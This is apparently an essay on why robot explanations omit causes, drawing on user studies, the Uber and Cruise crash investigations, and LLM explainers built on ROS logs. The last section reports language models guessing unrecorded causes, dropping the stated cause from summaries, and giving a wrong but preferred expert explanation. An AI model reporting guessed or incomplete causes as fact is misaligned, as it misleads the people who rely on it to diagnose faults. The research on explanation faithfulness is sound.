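When the bin was empty and the robot said what had failed but not why, 52% of participants decided that there were screws in the bin and the robot couldn't detect them. Only 5% made that mistake when the robot gave no explanation, and the most common answer then was "not sure". The robot's statement, "I was not able to detect screw", was true, but it suggests that there was a screw to detect. A worker who believed this might check the camera instead of refilling the bin.

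The partial explanation also raised correct answers from 24% to 38%. It replaced uncertain answers with definite ones, more of which were wrong than right. Across all the videos, when the robot added what had failed, average trust rose from 3.66 to 4.08 on a seven-point scale, and participants' confidence in their diagnoses rose from 5.21 to 5.72. LeMasurier and colleagues didn't report trust for the empty bin alone, so it's unclear whether the people who were misled also trusted the robot more.

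The robot that named the cause did best on every measure, with a trust score of 4.47. However, it also spoke earlier, as soon as a check failed, so timing may explain some of its advantage. The two less informative robots ran the same behaviour tree and spoke at the same point, so the added words are the most likely reason for the extra wrong answers.

A longer account can have a similar effect. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, analysed 238 sets of responses to videos of a simulated robot that inspected a gas station and failed its missions. Participants identified what had gone wrong, read the robot's explanation and then answered again, so the experimenters could measure how the explanation had changed each answer and the person's confidence in it. Different groups read different explanations:

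- The control explanation only repeated the robot's goal of moving from point A to point B.
- A short account said that the robot couldn't follow its planned path.
- A short account with a cause added that the robot was low on power.
- A history described how the robot had set off, slowed down and stopped.
- A history with a cause described the same events and gave low power as the reason.

Only the two explanations with a cause improved people's answers. The history without a cause made people significantly more confident than the control did, but their answers were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so. Robb and colleagues call this misplaced confidence and warn that it could affect real-world decisions.

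Trust ratings did little to reveal the problem. Trust was highest for the history with a cause, and significantly higher than for the control or the short account without a cause. But it did not differ significantly between the two histories, although only the one with a cause helped people find the fault. A manufacturer that tested explanations only with a trust questionnaire could easily have approved both histories.

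### Whether people notice the gap

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but no content, such as "I stopped because I had to stop". If people accepted such explanations as readily as real ones, they would be unlikely to notice a subtler omission.

The robots in these two experiments came close to giving placebic explanations, and people responded poorly to them. Robb and colleagues' control explanation gave participants no new information. It barely changed their answers or their confidence, and it produced the lowest trust. In LeMasurier and colleagues' experiment, only 7 of 186 participants preferred the robot that just announced its failure, while 49 preferred the one that said what had failed and 127 preferred the one that said why. Neither of the empty statements contained the word "because", so these experiments don't show whether an empty reason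 would have worked better than no reason.

People therefore seem able to recognise an explanation that tells them nothing, but not one that gives relevant information and leaves out the cause. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same danger in explanations of AI predictions, from which users infer incorrect information that nobody has stated. The paper proposes pairing explanations so that each compensates for what the other lacks. The hospital robot's answer probably belongs with the partial explanations, because "best" sounds like a reason.

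Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, studied the same distinction with users of intelligent software rather than robots. They compared soundness (telling "nothing but the truth") with completeness (telling "the whole truth") and found that completeness mattered more for people's mental models. To the researchers' surprise, adding certain kinds of information also made people think the explanations were more worth the effort of reading.

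The explanation "I took the best available route" is sound but incomplete. If Kulesza and colleagues' result carries over to robots, completeness matters more than soundness to users' understanding, and a company that checks only whether each sentence is true is checking the less important property. But a mental model describes how a system works in general, so a robot could give a thorough account of cost maps and planners and still not mention that its scanner had reported a person that morning.

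### Predicting the robot's next decision

Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, tested prediction directly, and with people who had just met the robot. For four days they left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building, where it tried to start conversations. It gave everyone it could see a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{confidence in detecting the person} \times \text{engagement}$$

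The robot scored each person's engagement by how near they were and whether they and the robot were looking at each other. It addressed the person with the highest score if that score passed a threshold, and otherwise greeted nobody in particular.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3, Person A has a confidence of 0.9 and an engagement of 0.6, and Person B has 0.8 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.54 and 0.40, so the robot addresses A. If A had been looking away, with an engagement of 0.3, A's score would have been 0.27 and the robot would have addressed B. "Because they were looking at me" therefore gives a reason that affected the robot's choice. The software found such reasons by changing one variable at a time in a model of the robot's decisions. When it found several, it picked one at random, so even these explanations could leave out a cause.

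After an encounter, the participant saw a photograph of the scene on the robot's tablet. A control group read only what the robot had done, for example that it had tried to get Person A to talk to it. A second group also read the reason, and a third read the reason and a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had not been looking at it. Everyone then imagined that a person called Bob was also there, two metres from the robot, and chose what the robot would do if something about Bob were different. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

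Love and colleagues tested 115 people and excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once, leaving 92. The average score was 0.06 in the control group, 0.23 in the group that read a reason and 0.03 in the group that also read a counterfactual. In a group of about 30, a score of 0.23 means about seven more right answers than wrong ones, and the other two scores mean one or two more.

In Love and colleagues' regressions, giving a reason significantly improved prediction, and adding a counterfactual significantly reduced it again. The averages offer weaker support. They differ by 0.17 and 0.20, and the published spreads and group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.23 for each difference. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance, so the result needs to be replicated in a larger study before designers rely on it.

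Love and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons why the counterfactual might do harm. It may have given people too much to take in, or it may have given them a false idea of what the robot wanted. If people read that the robot would have addressed Person C had C been more engaged, they could conclude that it had wanted to talk to C and settled for A. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also didn't measure satisfaction or trust, because Love and colleagues wanted to keep the test short for people on their way somewhere else.

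### A guide robot's explanations

Blind users depend more on a robot's explanations because they often can't look for themselves. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which a four-legged robot led people along a hallway by a rigid handle. A camera and an object detector identified chairs and pedestrians, Nav2 planned the route, and a language model turned this information into spoken comments of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

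Of the twelve participants, two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person walked two paths under three conditions. After every walk, they rated the robot on a five-point scale, using 14 statements about trust and seven about satisfaction with the explanations.

| | Obstacles only | Obstacles and route | Obstacles and route, more often |
|---|---|---|---|
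| Planned route given to the language model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Camera frames per comment | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Seconds between comments | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average satisfaction | 3.30 | 3.74 | 3.26 |

The conditions differed in several ways. When the language model was given the route, its prompt also explained how to read and use it. When the model was given only obstacles, the prompt contained an extra sentence saying the user wanted to avoid them. The condition with more frequent comments also gave the model a longer history of camera frames. Any of these changes could have affected the ratings.

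The condition with the route and less frequent comments scored highest. After correction for multiple comparisons, its lead in satisfaction was still significant over the condition with more frequent comments, but not over the obstacles-only condition. The latter comparison matters most here because it tests the effect of leaving out the planned route. However, people rated explanations with the route significantly higher on the single question about completeness, which is some evidence that they notice a gap when it concerns where they are about to walk. Trust was also higher with the route and less frequent comments (3.81) than with more frequent comments (3.49), but this difference was not significant after correction.

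Satisfaction and trust were closely correlated (0.949), and Young and colleagues take this as a reason to improve explanations to increase trust. But the same people gave both ratings right after the same walk, and a smooth walk could have raised both.

None of these ratings measures faithfulness. The language model received a list of nearby objects and, in two conditions, the planned route, but nothing that linked the objects to the route. If a chair stood on the left where the hallway bends right, "Chair on left, moving right" would be true and sound like an explanation, even if the robot would have made the same turn without the chair. A person in an eye mask would feel the robot turn right either way and have no reason to rate the comment lower.

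The robot sometimes announced a turn that didn't come, and one sighted participant noticed the mismatch and was less satisfied as a result. People can catch a wrong prediction like this when the next few steps contradict it, but a wrong cause can fit everything that happens afterwards. The detector also failed to recognise walls and support beams, which left them out of the language model's input. The model therefore couldn't warn participants about them, and some participants had minor collisions with them.

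The two blind or visually impaired participants both said they trusted the robot because it spoke in a definite way. One said that the robot "knew what it was talking about, it wasn't guessing". But a language model had produced the confident wording from incomplete information. In the obstacles-only condition, Young and colleagues' example comment ends with "Continue forward safely", though the model hadn't been given the robot's planned path.

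Experiments that score people's diagnoses can reveal more than ratings because the experimenters know what really happened, but these experiments still can't establish that an explanation is faithful. A robot might always say that it failed because a bin was empty, whatever its sensors detect. If the bin really is empty in the video, participants would believe the robot and choose the right answer, so its explanation would score well despite being unconnected to the robot's own process. To detect this, the experimenters would have to fill the bin, make the robot fail for another reason and check whether its explanation changed, which they could do without participants.

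### The cost of longer explanations

Designers can reasonably object that people may stop listening if explanations include more causes. Love and colleagues' counterfactuals may have overloaded their readers, and sighted participants in the guide-robot experiment found a comment every two seconds excessive. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose actions by combining beliefs, desires and intentions. He found no clear benefit from explanations overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

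An explanation that includes the cause can be shorter than one that leaves it out. In Robb and colleagues' example of a robot with a low battery, the history without a cause has 32 words and the short account with a cause has 21. The shorter account helped people identify faults, and the longer one didn't. For the hospital robot, "I took the best available route" has six words and "my scanner reported a person in corridor A" has eight, so including the detection adds two words.

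A contrastive question also keeps the answer short, because the robot can leave out everything that the two options have in common. In Winikoff's computational tests, answers to "why X instead of F?" were significantly shorter than answers to "why X?" In his experiment with people, he found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. This is encouraging for "why B and not A?", although preference and trust don't show that people understood the decision better.

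The right amount of detail also depends on the listener. The two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report the overload that sighted people did, and Young and colleagues suggest that these two needed frequent updates to keep their bearings. Two people are too few to establish this, but the difference is a reason not to set the length of explanations by testing sighted people in masks. Expertise may matter too. Robb and colleagues tested members of the public, and expect that trained operators might find the history with a cause too wordy. In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues had found that operators of remote vehicles did best with explanations that offered several possible reasons in few words.

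Another option is to let people ask for more detail. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries of the data behind AI systems with detailed explanations shown either all at once or step by step. People who received the details step by step took in much more material than those who read summaries, but reported a similar mental load. People who saw all the details at once didn't consistently critique the material better than those who saw only a summary. Users found the summaries more comfortable, but the researchers caution that ease of use doesn't make an explanation adequate. A hospital robot could also explain itself in steps, naming the detection first and giving the cost setting only on request.

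What an explanation says also affects how people judge its timing. In LeMasurier and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the timing of "I could not complete my task" at 3.76 out of 7 and the timing of the statement about what had failed at 4.35, although the robot spoke at the same point both times. One participant complained that the robot had stood still for a long time and then explained nothing. People may be more willing to wait if they learn something at the end.

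Timing can also create an impression of cause. According to *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*, people readily see a robot's perception signal as the cause of its action if the signal comes no more than 600 milliseconds before the action. With a longer delay, or with the action first, the impression breaks down. A designer could use this to make a real detection easier to understand, for instance by having the hospital robot flash a light when it detects a person, just before it turns away. But if the light flashed half a second before every turn, people would probably think the robot had seen somebody each time, even when it turned because a fleet manager had closed the corridor.

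## Crash investigations: causes missing from the first accounts

The experimenters who tested people's diagnoses already knew why the robot had failed. After a real accident, investigators have to work out the cause from whatever the machine recorded, and by then other people have usually begun to explain what happened.

Two crashes of self-driving cars show what it takes to recover causes missing from first accounts. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman about 20 feet. The accounts came from a vehicle operator, executives, lawyers and press officers rather than the cars, so these crashes don't test a robot's own explanations. Both crashes were investigated closely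 because they ended so badly. Two such cases can't show how often first accounts leave out a cause without a comparison group of ordinary incidents investigated just as closely.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of detections

The car in Tempe was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that connected her to the driving system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), presents evidence that contradicts her account. A camera inside the car had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her phone records showed that it was streaming a television show.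 She looked down towards the bottom of the console 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't used it for 19 minutes.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. The operator didn't brake because she was distracted, but that doesn't explain why the car failed to brake on its own.

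A video from the car's forward-facing camera suggests an answer to that second question, and the answer is wrong. The woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, as if she had come out of the dark too late for anyone to react. But investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that they could see considerably better than the video suggests, and the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what the software did next:

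| Seconds before impact | Classified as | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, with no predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternated between the same two predictions |
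| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, dropped the steering plan and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

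The changes of classification disrupted the software's predictions of the woman's movement. The software normally used an object's type and earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the type changed. Three successive positions, each closer to the car's lane, would have shown that she was crossing, but after each change the software had only one position, which wasn't enough to detect that she was moving. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

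The delay in braking was deliberate. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly braking could increase (5 m/s³). If preventing a collision required more than that, the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake up to its limit if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

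Under Uber's limits, the car would probably still have hit the woman without the delay, but at a lower speed. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left. Braking at once would have slowed it by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, so it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. To avoid her, the software needed to predict her path earlier.

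Two companies used the recorded data to test what would have happened otherwise. Uber ran the sensor data through a later version of its software, which no longer discarded an object's earlier positions or delayed braking. Uber told NTSB investigators that this version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. But the new version also differed in other ways, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

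Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking on, which in the real car was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Across 20 variations of the woman's movements, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and both companies had an interest in how their products performed. Still, the results make the decision to switch off Volvo's braking a likely but-for cause. The operator's distraction was another likely one, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

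### San Francisco: a frontal collision taken for a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped and then moved off with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about which part of the car had hit her. When the bumper touched her, the collision software looked up the position it had last tracked for the object. She was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the laser scanners, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal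 impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the position. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped for good after one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, which put the system into a fault state.

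Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Its description suggests that each was a but-for cause, because the car would apparently have stayed where it was if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

The car moved the second time because its software was wrong about where the woman was. The software had also kept losing its classification of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this had not contributed to the second movement, because the car was programmed to respond to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian. Cruise's chief legal officer later described the state regulator's main concern as a failure to tell a person from another object under the car. Somebody who had only the classifications, and not the rule that used them, could easily have concluded that the car drove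 on because it hadn't recognised a person.

### What Cruise told reporters and officials

Less than three hours after the crash, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop very briefly, but the statement left out that it then dragged the woman, which the staff didn't yet know. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved on with the woman underneath. Senior leaders discussed this at 6:45 and decided not to update what Cruise had told the press. Its press officers kept giving reporters the same sentence well into the afternoon.

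Cruise also briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that morning. NHTSA had asked beforehand how the car was controlled before the crash and "following impact", so its question covered the second movement. The Cruise team planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and according to at least two people at the meeting, he at one point paused the video at the impact to take questions and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon.

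A federal order required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash, but its first written report, filed the next day, also left out the car's second movement. A paralegal prepared the ten-day report, which said there were no updates. The 30-day report was the first to disclose that the car had pulled the woman forward. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

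California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Cruise disagreed over whether the DMV had been able to see the full video at its briefing. On 16 October, DMV and highway patrol officials asked why the car had moved forward. Cruise answered that the collision had triggered a manoeuvre to pull over to the side of the road. Whether or not its staff knew the full cause by then, Cruise gave the rule the car had followed but did not say that the rule applied because the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. This answer is the closest parallel in either case to "I took the best available route". It was true and relevant, but it wouldn't have led an engineer to the fault. Eight days later the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the movement.

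Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting press reports that the Cruise car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing on GM's. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, however, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

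### What a record must hold

Investigators could find these causes because both cars had recorded far more than their movements. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and the module for Volvo's collision-avoidance systems had recorded nothing about those systems because they were switched off. An investigator with only those modules could have established the car's speed and braking, but not that its sensors had been detecting something for 5.6 seconds. Uber's system recorded the detections, classifications and predicted paths, and Uber had to hand them over and play them back for the NTSB.

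The record also needs to include the alternatives that the software rejected. In Tempe, the software planned to steer around the woman, dropped the plan 0.3 seconds later, and then held back braking for a second. A log of executed commands would show neither the abandoned plan nor the withheld braking, because neither reached the wheels. Similarly, the hospital robot's record needs to include the score for corridor A, because a log of only the chosen path through B wouldn't show why the robot chose B over A.

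The state of the software, including its version, settings and map, matters just as much. Nobody can understand why the car in Tempe did nothing for a second without knowing that the installed version had a one-second delay. In San Francisco, part of the cause was a label in a map. If a company corrects such a map after a crash and keeps no copy of the old one, later investigators can't find out why the car rejected the place where it had stopped, or rerun the decision.

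The records of a crash need a common clock, because causes come before their effects and some of these events were a few hundredths of a second apart. The NTSB checked Uber's record of the car's motion against Volvo's and found them consistent. But a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the planned slowdown had started before the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

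A good record is of little use if the people giving the explanation haven't looked at it. According to the investigation that Cruise released, the full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees got no notification until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had uploaded. A contractor's photographs of the scene, including a trail of blood, were in a company database by 2:23. More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 on, but its access records didn't show who had viewed which pictures. Cruise could reconstruct a stop by its car that lasted less than a tenth of a second, but its security staff couldn't establish from the presenter's computer which video he had shown the DMV on a screen for 20 minutes.

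### Recorders, rules and tampering

The US regulation on event data recorders, the devices that save data around a crash, requires much less than the investigators needed. It covers data such as speed, braking, seat belt use and airbag deployment. In December 2024, NHTSA amended it to lengthen the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and raise the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten, though carmakers weren't due to comply until after 2026. The longer record would cover the whole Tempe timeline, and the higher rate would probably catch the Cruise car's brief stop, which the old rate could miss. But neither version requires a record of how the car's software classified an object or which plans it rejected.

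UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for cars that keep themselves in lane, requires a separate record of events such as the system switching on, a request for the driver to take over, or the start of an automatic manoeuvre to stop safely. A record like this from the Cruise car could have shown that it had begun to pull over, but not that its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact.

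Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in general in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why the robot behaved as it did. In the hospital, such a recorder could preserve the detection and the blocked corridor after the robot had erased both from its map. Its usefulness would depend on which internal states the designers judged relevant.

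A recorder's data is also weak evidence if the recorder's owner can edit it. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorder for mobile robots running ROS that makes later edits detectable. The robot saves its messages in standard ROS recording files. At intervals, the software computes a digital fingerprint of selected messages, which changes if anybody alters them. It stores the fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anybody rewriting an old entry would have to redo every later block as well. An investigator can recompute the fingerprint from the robot's files and compare it with the published one.

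The fingerprints take up little space, so the bulky sensor data can stay off the blockchain. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues report that their recorder has little effect on the robot's performance even at high data rates, though the effect grows when it records in finer detail.

A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the messages since the software computed it. It can't show that the scanner was right, or reveal whether somebody altered a message beforehand or the robot failed to record one. The system also filters the log to remove what its designers consider inessential. If the filter drops the detection, the remaining record can pass every check and still lack the reason for the detour. The safeguard would also have been little help to the officials whom Cruise briefed in October 2023, because nobody has suggested that the company altered the car's data, and the full video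 already showed the dragging.

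## Explanations written from robot logs by language models

A nurse who wants to know why a robot took corridor B can't read its recordings. Large language models can answer questions about text logs in ordinary sentences, so several research groups have used them to write robots' explanations.

A robotics group at the University of León in Spain has built a series of these explainers. Its first, from 2023, used fixed rules instead of a language model. *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Scheltinga and Pek, 2024) reports that the program answered only two questions, one of which was "Why have you changed the path?" If the robot's distance from its goal had risen past one threshold and there was an obstacle within another, the program printed "I have changed the planned path because there was an obstacle". The programmers had written this explanation in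 advance, and the program didn't check whether the obstacle had caused the change. If a fleet manager closed corridor A while a linen trolley was near the robot, the program would attribute the change to the trolley.

### From log entries to an answer

Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, let people ask whatever they liked. Their system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up material that seems relevant and gives it to a language model along with the question:

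1. The system collects the text messages that the robot's programs write while it runs.
2. A language model turns each message into a vector, a long list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system stores the vectors in a database.
4. When somebody asks a question, the system searches the database for the messages closest to it.
5. The system puts those messages and the question into a prewritten template, and a language model writes the answer.

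This method works on any robot that runs ROS 2, because they all log text messages. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues tried it on a navigation exercise from the European Robotics League, a robot competition, and asked technical users to rate the explanations in a questionnaire. Scheltinga and Pek's adapted version of the questionnaire includes the statement that the explanation agrees with the behaviour "shown in the logs". An engineer can judge that, but an explanation can agree with the whole log even if the cause was never recorded there.

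A ROS robot sends its laser scans, cost maps and paths as numerical data on channels separate from its text messages, so a program that reads only text doesn't receive them. In the corridor example, a text log might show that the planned path had grown from 20 m to 32 m. An obstacle is a likely reason, but a closure by the fleet manager would produce the same log entry. Even if a language model correctly infers an obstacle, it can't tell from the path's length whether the obstacle was a visitor or a trolley.

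### A description from the camera

The León group acknowledged this limit and tried to remove it with a camera. In *Enhancing Robot Explanation Capabilities through Vision-Language Models* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024), a small program monitors the length of the planned path. When the path grows sharply, the program writes a message to the log, and a separate model that can process images describes what the camera shows at that moment. The description also goes into the log as text, so the system can retrieve it like any other message.

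The group tested the system in a simulated hospital, where a robot set off along a clear path and then went around a person who blocked it. The explainer reported that the camera log described "a person's hand with blue and white stripes" and that this had "likely contributed" to the detour. The camera image did show a person's arm in front of the robot. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that descriptions of camera images make explanations more accurate.

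One simulated run is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the user's wording made the task easier. The user told the system to "pay attention to camera logs" and asked "Did the robot encounter any obstacles during navigation?" and then "What type of obstacle?" A nurse who knew to ask about obstacles would already know part of the answer. The wording probably also helped the search, because a question containing "camera" and "obstacles" is close to log messages about them. "Why did you go that way?" contains neither word. The test shows that the system can describe an obstacle when asked about one, but not that it would mention the obstacle unprompted.

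The explanation may also name things that played no part in the planning. If the simulated robot planned on a cost map like Nav2's, it avoided a group of occupied cells, and nothing in the planner represented a hand or its stripes. A scanner mounted near the floor might have registered the person's feet. In the hospital, a nurse could walk past the camera while the scanner registers a trolley behind her. The image model would describe the nurse, and the language model would receive this description next to a message about a longer path. Because the path's length triggers the description, a closure by the fleet manager would also produce a description of whatever was in view. If that was a nurse, the robot could accurately say "My camera showed a nurse when my route changed", but not "I changed my route because of a nurse".

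The trigger can also miss obstacles. If the robot detects the person before it plans its first path, it chooses B from the start. The path never gets longer, so no description enters the log.

*Trust Through Transparency* (2025) presents a similar ROS 2 explainer that uses captions from BLIP, a separate image model. One of its measures is how well the explanations match people's expectations. People expect robots to stop for people, so an explainer that always gave a person as the cause of a stop would do well on that measure, whatever the actual cause.

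### Four points at which a cause is lost

Any of these systems can leave a cause out of an explanation in four ways. The robot may never log it, the search may not retrieve it, or the language model may omit it or replace it with a guess.

Scheltinga and Pek, of Delft University of Technology, published a robot log that doesn't include the cause of the failure. They sent a simulated robot to three waypoints, the last of which was inside an obstacle on its map. The log contains "Failed to get a plan", two attempts to clear the map, a turn on the spot and "Failed to reach waypoint 3", but not the word "obstacle". The hospital robot's log would have the same gap if its detector sent detections to the map as data without writing a text message. A log filter like the one Fernández-Becerra and colleagues use can also remove the cause from a log.

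Developers can add messages to a robot's log. The Delft researchers did so, and one of their later logs contains the line "New obstacle detected at position (1.5, -3.5)". Adding messages takes little effort and works well for causes the programmer anticipates.

The search can miss the detection even when it is in the log, because it looks for messages that resemble the question, and the message recording the cause may not. The nurse asks "Why did you go that way?", while the detector may have logged "Track 12: class 0, confidence 0.81", where 0 is the code for a person. The robot also plans a path every second, so the log is full of messages about paths, which the search may return instead.

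The León system can reduce this repetition with a method called maximal marginal relevance, according to Scheltinga, in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. It favours messages that resemble the question but differ from those it has already chosen. In its standard form, a message $e$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(e) = \lambda\, s(e, q) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{c \in C} s(e, c)$$

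where $q$ is the question, $C$ is the set of messages already chosen, $s$ measures how similar two texts are and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the system has already chosen "New path to ward, 32 m". The similarities below are invented, but they show how the method works:

| Message | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the chosen message | Score |
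|---|---|---|---|
| New path to ward, 31 m | 0.61 | 0.98 | −0.185 |
| Track 12: class 0, confidence 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Battery at 84%, no charging stop needed | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The method rejects the second path message and ranks the detection above it, which is an improvement. But the battery message scores even higher, and the battery had nothing to do with the detour. If the prompt has room for only two messages, the language model does not receive the detection.

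Searching by time avoids some of this. Pixel Robotics' *Analyzing rosbags with LLMs and SQL + queryable Nav2 behavior trees*, a forum post by engineers who build pallet-moving robots, describes a system that stores recordings in a database and lets a language model write queries for it. The engineers also extended Nav2's logging so that the model can query what the behaviour tree did. A query by time could return everything the robot recorded in the five seconds before its route changed, including the detection, however the messages were worded.

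The language model can also omit a cause that it was given. With the detection and the new path both in its prompt, it might still write "I took the best available route", which is consistent with both. In a similar case in Delft, a robot failed to reach a waypoint because the waypoint lay outside its map. The model's answer gave this reason in its first paragraph, but the summary at the end said only "Failed due to planning issues". An interface that displayed only the summary would have left out the cause.

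Finally, the model may fill a gap with a guess. Scheltinga and Pek asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about the log with no mention of an obstacle. Its answer was that "obstacles or navigation difficulties" had impeded the robot. After further training, the model gave a more careful answer, which included the caveat that the log didn't explicitly record any obstacles but still gave the repeated failures as evidence of an obstruction. Both answers happened to be right, but in the hospital, a model that guessed in the same way would report that somebody was in corridor A when in fact the fleet manager had closed it.

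A later answer from the Delft project shows that experts may prefer a guess. The robot had the same three waypoints and the same failure at the last one, so the task was probably the same. Scheltinga had GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, rewrite the original answer for experts, and the new version suggested that the cost maps might be badly configured or that there were obstacles "that were not accounted for". If the task was the same, this was wrong, because the map included the obstacle and the planner correctly refused to plan a path into it. Yet 12 of 17 roboticists preferred this version to the original, which reported only that the robot couldn't get a valid plan. The roboticists also rated the new version significantly higher for improving their understanding. They had the log but not the robot's map, so they couldn't have known that the suggestion was wrong.

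### Training a model on robot logs

The Delft project tried to improve explanations by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of the task. Scheltinga recorded 75 runs of a simulated robot in five kinds of scenario. In some, obstacles appeared that weren't on the map, and in others, a waypoint couldn't be reached. She paired the logs with questions to make 900 examples, used 80% of the data to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small open model, and kept the rest for testing.

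The training method, LoRA, leaves each original matrix of weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $B$ has 8 columns, the correction has about 65,000 numbers, while $W$ has 16.8 million. This makes it practical to train on a small set of examples.

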